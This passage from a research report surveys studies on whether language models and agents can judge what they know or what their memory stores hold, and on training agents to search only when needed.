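| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7 → 55.6 |

The small models became about as good at judging their own knowledge as the best of the much larger ones, although they still knew far fewer answers. The improvement also carried over to a prompt that no training example had used, which told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. With this prompt, the 3B model's choice between answering and abstaining matched its knowledge in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%.

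A model might score well by recognising which subjects are widely known, without any information about its own memory. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the fictional questions was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without ESMA. The events were invented, so general fame cannot explain the improvement, but familiarity with the questions might. The model answered about half of the questions correctly, and if these were mostly the ones from its fine-tuning, it could have said yes to any question whose wording had appeared there.

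Park and colleagues compare each judgment with whether the model answers correctly, so they measure how well it predicts its own recall. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can fail to recall a fact that its weights encode. If the model says yes to such a fact, that counts as a false alarm in *d′*, whereas Hart would have counted a correct prediction if the participant then recognised the answer. To repeat Hart's test on a model, an experimenter could select the questions it fails, ask it which answers it would recognise, and then give it several answers to choose from.

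### Judging a store from its summary

A model's weights come with no summary of their contents, but a program can keep one for an external store. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested what models can judge from such a summary before searching the store. They studied records that an agent should no longer use. For example, if a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it, an agent that retrieves the plan but misses the cancellation may still give advice about the hike.

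The summary counts how many records are active, superseded (a newer value has replaced them), retracted (the user cancelled the plan) or expired (the event is over). One summary lists 377 active records, 197 superseded, one retracted and 49 expired. The summary also lists attribute names, such as "hiking_preference", and shows which have superseded values. It omits the values themselves, so a program can share the summary without disclosing them, although a name such as "cancer_treatment" would reveal a lot on its own.

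The model uses this summary and a question to estimate the probability that the store holds outdated information about the question's subject. The wording of a question can reveal the answer, so Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of one store that differ in a single attribute. One question is "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?" The table shows the parts of the summary that change.

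| Part of the summary | The trip is on | The trip is cancelled | No record of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted records in the store | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Records in the category | 55 active | 55 active, 1 retracted | 54 active |
| "trip_plan" among the attribute names | yes | yes | no |
| Right judgment | nothing outdated | outdated record | nothing outdated |

A model given only the question would produce the same estimate for all three versions, so its AUROC would be 0.50. Of the 148 questions, 88 concern superseded values, 30 cancelled plans, and 30 expired events.

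For comparison, the researchers used a simple lookup with no language model reasoning. It compares the question's embedding with that of each name on the list of superseded attributes and takes the highest similarity as its score. The next table gives the AUROC over all 444 combinations of question and store. The second column is for summaries that also list the names of attributes with retracted or expired records.

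| Reader of the summary | Names of superseded attributes only | Names for all outdated states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |

### When a language model beats the lookup

The lists of superseded names were short, averaging 2.6 names. On questions about superseded values, no model reliably beat the lookup, which scored 0.92. Luna, Sol and Opus scored 0.93 to 0.94. This part of the task is easy because a question about hikes, for example, resembles "hiking_preference" much more than "exam_date".

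Luna, Sol and Opus score higher overall because they also use the counts. In the Carnival example, the lookup gives all three versions the same score, but these models can respond to the extra retracted record. When Mullick and Tüzün moved the extra count to another version of the store, the three models followed it and their scores fell by 0.28 to 0.33. GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku hardly used the counts, and deleting them all changed their scores by at most 0.01.

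If a user plans trips to Brazil and Japan and then cancels one, a summary that gives only a count may look the same whichever trip was cancelled. Listing the names of cancelled and expired attributes solves this problem, and it improved the score of every reader tested with such a summary.

Longer lists are harder to search by similarity. When the researchers padded the list of superseded names to 60, the lookup's score on superseded values fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07 and scored 0.13 to 0.14 above the lookup, while the other three models' scores fell along with the lookup's. Part of this lead might come from list length, since the version with the outdated record always had one to three more names than the others. With length and counts held equal, Sol still led by 0.09, but Luna's lead was reliable on only one of two measures.

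Users sometimes want old information, as when someone asks how their taste in hikes has changed. When the instructions explained this, Luna, Sol and Opus separated such questions from ones about the present with scores of 0.88 to 0.99. GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku scored 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. But the questions contained obvious cues, and a program that checked for a fixed list of such cues did about as well as the best model.

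### What the store has to record

The summaries in these tests came from the correct labels for each record. Mullick and Tüzün also built summaries from what their own memory system, FR-Bank, had recorded, and tested them on a separate set of 661 questions. With these summaries, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Haiku's from 0.82 to 0.71 and the lookup's from 0.75 to 0.59.

FR-Bank marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as outdated, when only about 102 should have been. It also left an obsolete statement marked as active after 72% of changes from one value to another. Mem0 overwrites the old value in the records that a search returns, and only 12.7% of its entries showed even the time of an update. Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, marked 13 of the 34 outdated items it could have marked. It had never extracted 11 of the 34 from the conversations.

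An agent can therefore know the state of its store only to the extent that the store records it. A stronger model can make better use of a list of cancelled plans, but it cannot infer a cancellation missing from the summary. If the software team drops its Friday rule and the store keeps the old note without marking it as outdated, the agent has no reason to look for the change. Mullick and Tüzün recommend labelling outdated records and keeping them unless they must be deleted, and maintaining a list of the attributes those records concern.

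Such a list can also improve the search. A plain search that returned five records per question found 54 of the 104 records that should have warned the agent. Adding a program that fetched outdated records whose attribute names matched the question raised this to 85, with an average of only 5.4 records returned per question. Letting a language model decide when to fetch the outdated records worked no better than this name matching. When only the newest record for each attribute was kept, the search found none of the 26 that involved a cancelled plan.

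These results cover monitoring and search. Mullick and Tüzün did not establish whether a better judgment leads to a better answer from the agent. All the stores belonged to 40 invented users, and the cancelled and expired groups were small, so results for real stores could differ.

### Judgments that do not guide behaviour

Language models often fail to act on their own judgments. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of solving each problem before attempting it. The models were right more often on problems where they had rated their chances higher, but their ratings did not consistently affect how long they reasoned. People in the recall experiment, by contrast, searched longer when they had a better chance of success.

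Cao and colleagues then used the ratings to decide when the model should retry a problem. The model rates its chances before it starts and its confidence after each attempt, and a small classifier uses both ratings to accept the answer or request another attempt. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them reached only 53.7%, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement. The problems tested reasoning rather than stored facts, so the ratings were judgments of ability as much as of memory.

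Training can also teach an agent to act on its own judgment. In one puzzle from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object, and before each move it writes down which cups could still hide it. Untrained models often guessed right after listing several possible cups. Across the study's puzzles, they guessed on 3% to 68% of the turns where they still listed more than one possibility and the evidence was insufficient.

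The researchers rewarded the agent for continuing while the evidence allowed several answers and for answering once it allowed only one. After training, the agent guessed on at most 2.2% of the turns when several answers were still possible, but its lists were not consistently more accurate than before. The training therefore improved control much more than monitoring. The agent had its whole history in the context window, so it did not have to judge what it had stored elsewhere.

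### Learning when to search

For an agent with a search tool, good control means searching when, and only when, its weights do not hold the answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models underestimate what they know and that rewarding only correct final answers makes them use tools even more. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this overuse during training. By the 50th step, their agent searched for almost every question, and later about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

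Charging a fixed price for each search did not work, because the agent also stopped making necessary searches and its accuracy collapsed. SAAS instead estimates what the agent knows by having it attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If enough attempts without search succeed, the agent loses *αN* points for making *N* searches, where *α* is a fixed price. If only attempts with search succeed, it loses

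*α* max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ)

where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt. An agent that searches three times when one search would have been enough therefore loses 2*α*. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after the agent has learned to search well. The estimates have to be updated throughout training, because the agent keeps learning. In one run, the proportion of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300.

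A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy on seven sets of questions, with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes a similar method that also compares attempts with and without tools.

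An agent trained with SAAS decides whether to search based on whether it already knows the answer, but it may be unable to report whether it knows. In this report's terms, its choice to search is an indirect test of metamemory. A direct test would be to ask it in a separate session whether it knows the answer. If its searches matched its knowledge but its replies to this question did not, its metamemory would be implicit.

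Less work has trained agents to decide when to search their own records. *MemRetriever* (2026) trains a separate model to search an agent's long-term memory, filter the results and stop once it has enough evidence. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead train how the agent summarizes its work. After each summary, they ask the agent how far it has got and what information it still needs, and reward summaries that make it less uncertain when it answers. On texts of 3.5 million tokens, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 71.9 to 75.2. A confident but wrong summary would also make the agent less uncertain, so the reward depends on the final result as well.

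Before an agent acts, its activations may already contain a usable signal that it needs an earlier record. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations just before each of 72,912 decisions, and another model labelled the points at which the agent needed evidence that had left its context window. A linear probe of the activations predicted these points with an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for a prediction from simple features such as context length. The researchers did not test whether an agent would retrieve the right records more often if this signal triggered its searches.
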